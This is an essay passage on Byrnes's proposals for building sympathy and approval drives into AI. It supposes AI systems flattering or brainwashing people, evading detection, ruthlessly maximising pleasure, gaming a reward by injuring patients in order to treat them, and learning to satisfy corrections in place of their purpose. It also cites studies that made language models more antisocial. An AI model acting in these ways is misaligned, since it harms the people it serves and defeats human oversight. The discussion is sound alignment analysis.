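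Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for a signal that is positive when someone believes a friend is happy and negative when she believes he is suffering. He thinks it motivates people to help, but also to avoid noticing suffering. They may look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or unimportant, or persuade themselves that he is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps looking, and suggests that people do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate and partly out of love or anxiety.

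He expects that a powerful AI with sympathy as its only social drive would maximise pleasure ruthlessly. It might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever matter feels best. He would therefore add "Approval Reward", which a person gets from believing that people they admire think well of them. He argues that in humans it develops into pride in being honest and respecting what others want, which is why most people would not force a friend into a machine that produced constant bliss. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. If Lulla and colleagues' finding applies to machines, leaving out those drives could matter as much as adding sympathy.

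The desire for approval is also dangerous, because an AI that wants people to admire it might flatter them or, with enough power, brainwash them. Byrnes also worries that people behave well partly because they might get caught, and a superintelligence could make getting caught almost impossible. He thinks some kinds of pride would survive such an imbalance of power, but not automatically. The strength of each drive matters too. He expects sympathy to have a useful range of strengths, because very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing. He admits that this argument is not conclusive and that nobody knows where the range lies.

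Designers would also have to decide whose feelings count. An AI that cared about too few kinds of beings might treat people as people treat bacteria, while one that cared about too many things might spend a hospital's budget on objects that feel nothing, such as teddy bears. Byrnes leans towards an AI that cares about people specifically, with animals benefiting through people's concern for them. Pearce, who wants bumblebees included, would surely reject this. Anyone who aims to reduce suffering in general should too, because most people who care about animals still eat them.

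An AI that cares is also easier to exploit. Byrnes notes that anyone who cares about a person's feelings can be manipulated when that person fakes them. The AI would need to judge pain accurately as well as care about it, or it would give all its attention to the patient who complained the loudest.

If the AI were conscious, making it feel distress at others' pain would add to the suffering in the world. An AI that watched a thousand hospital wards might share the pain of every patient in them. Designers might prefer to give it something closer to the warmth that compassion training aims for, but rewarding it for relieving pain could give it a reason to cause pain. If it gained 8 units of satisfaction each time it relieved someone and lost 5 through the effort, it would benefit from injuring people and then treating them, as long as injuring them lost it less than 3. It would be safer to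 reward it when people are well than when it has helped them.

Whatever designers build in also has to last. Lulla and colleagues made leading language models behave more like antisocial people by training them on as few as 36 questionnaire items. Crable reports that instructions to be highly prosocial had much less effect and left the models roughly neutral. Byrnes describes a related dilemma for AI that keeps learning. If people keep correcting its values, it may learn to satisfy the corrections instead of their purpose. If they stop, its values may change in meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

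For now, Byrnes favours an AI that likes working out the truth and telling people, and that leaves them to decide. He expects this plan to fail but thinks the others he has considered are worse. In the hospital, such an AI would tell the nurse that soaking the gauze for another ten minutes would spare the man most of the pain, but the nurse would still have to be willing to wait.
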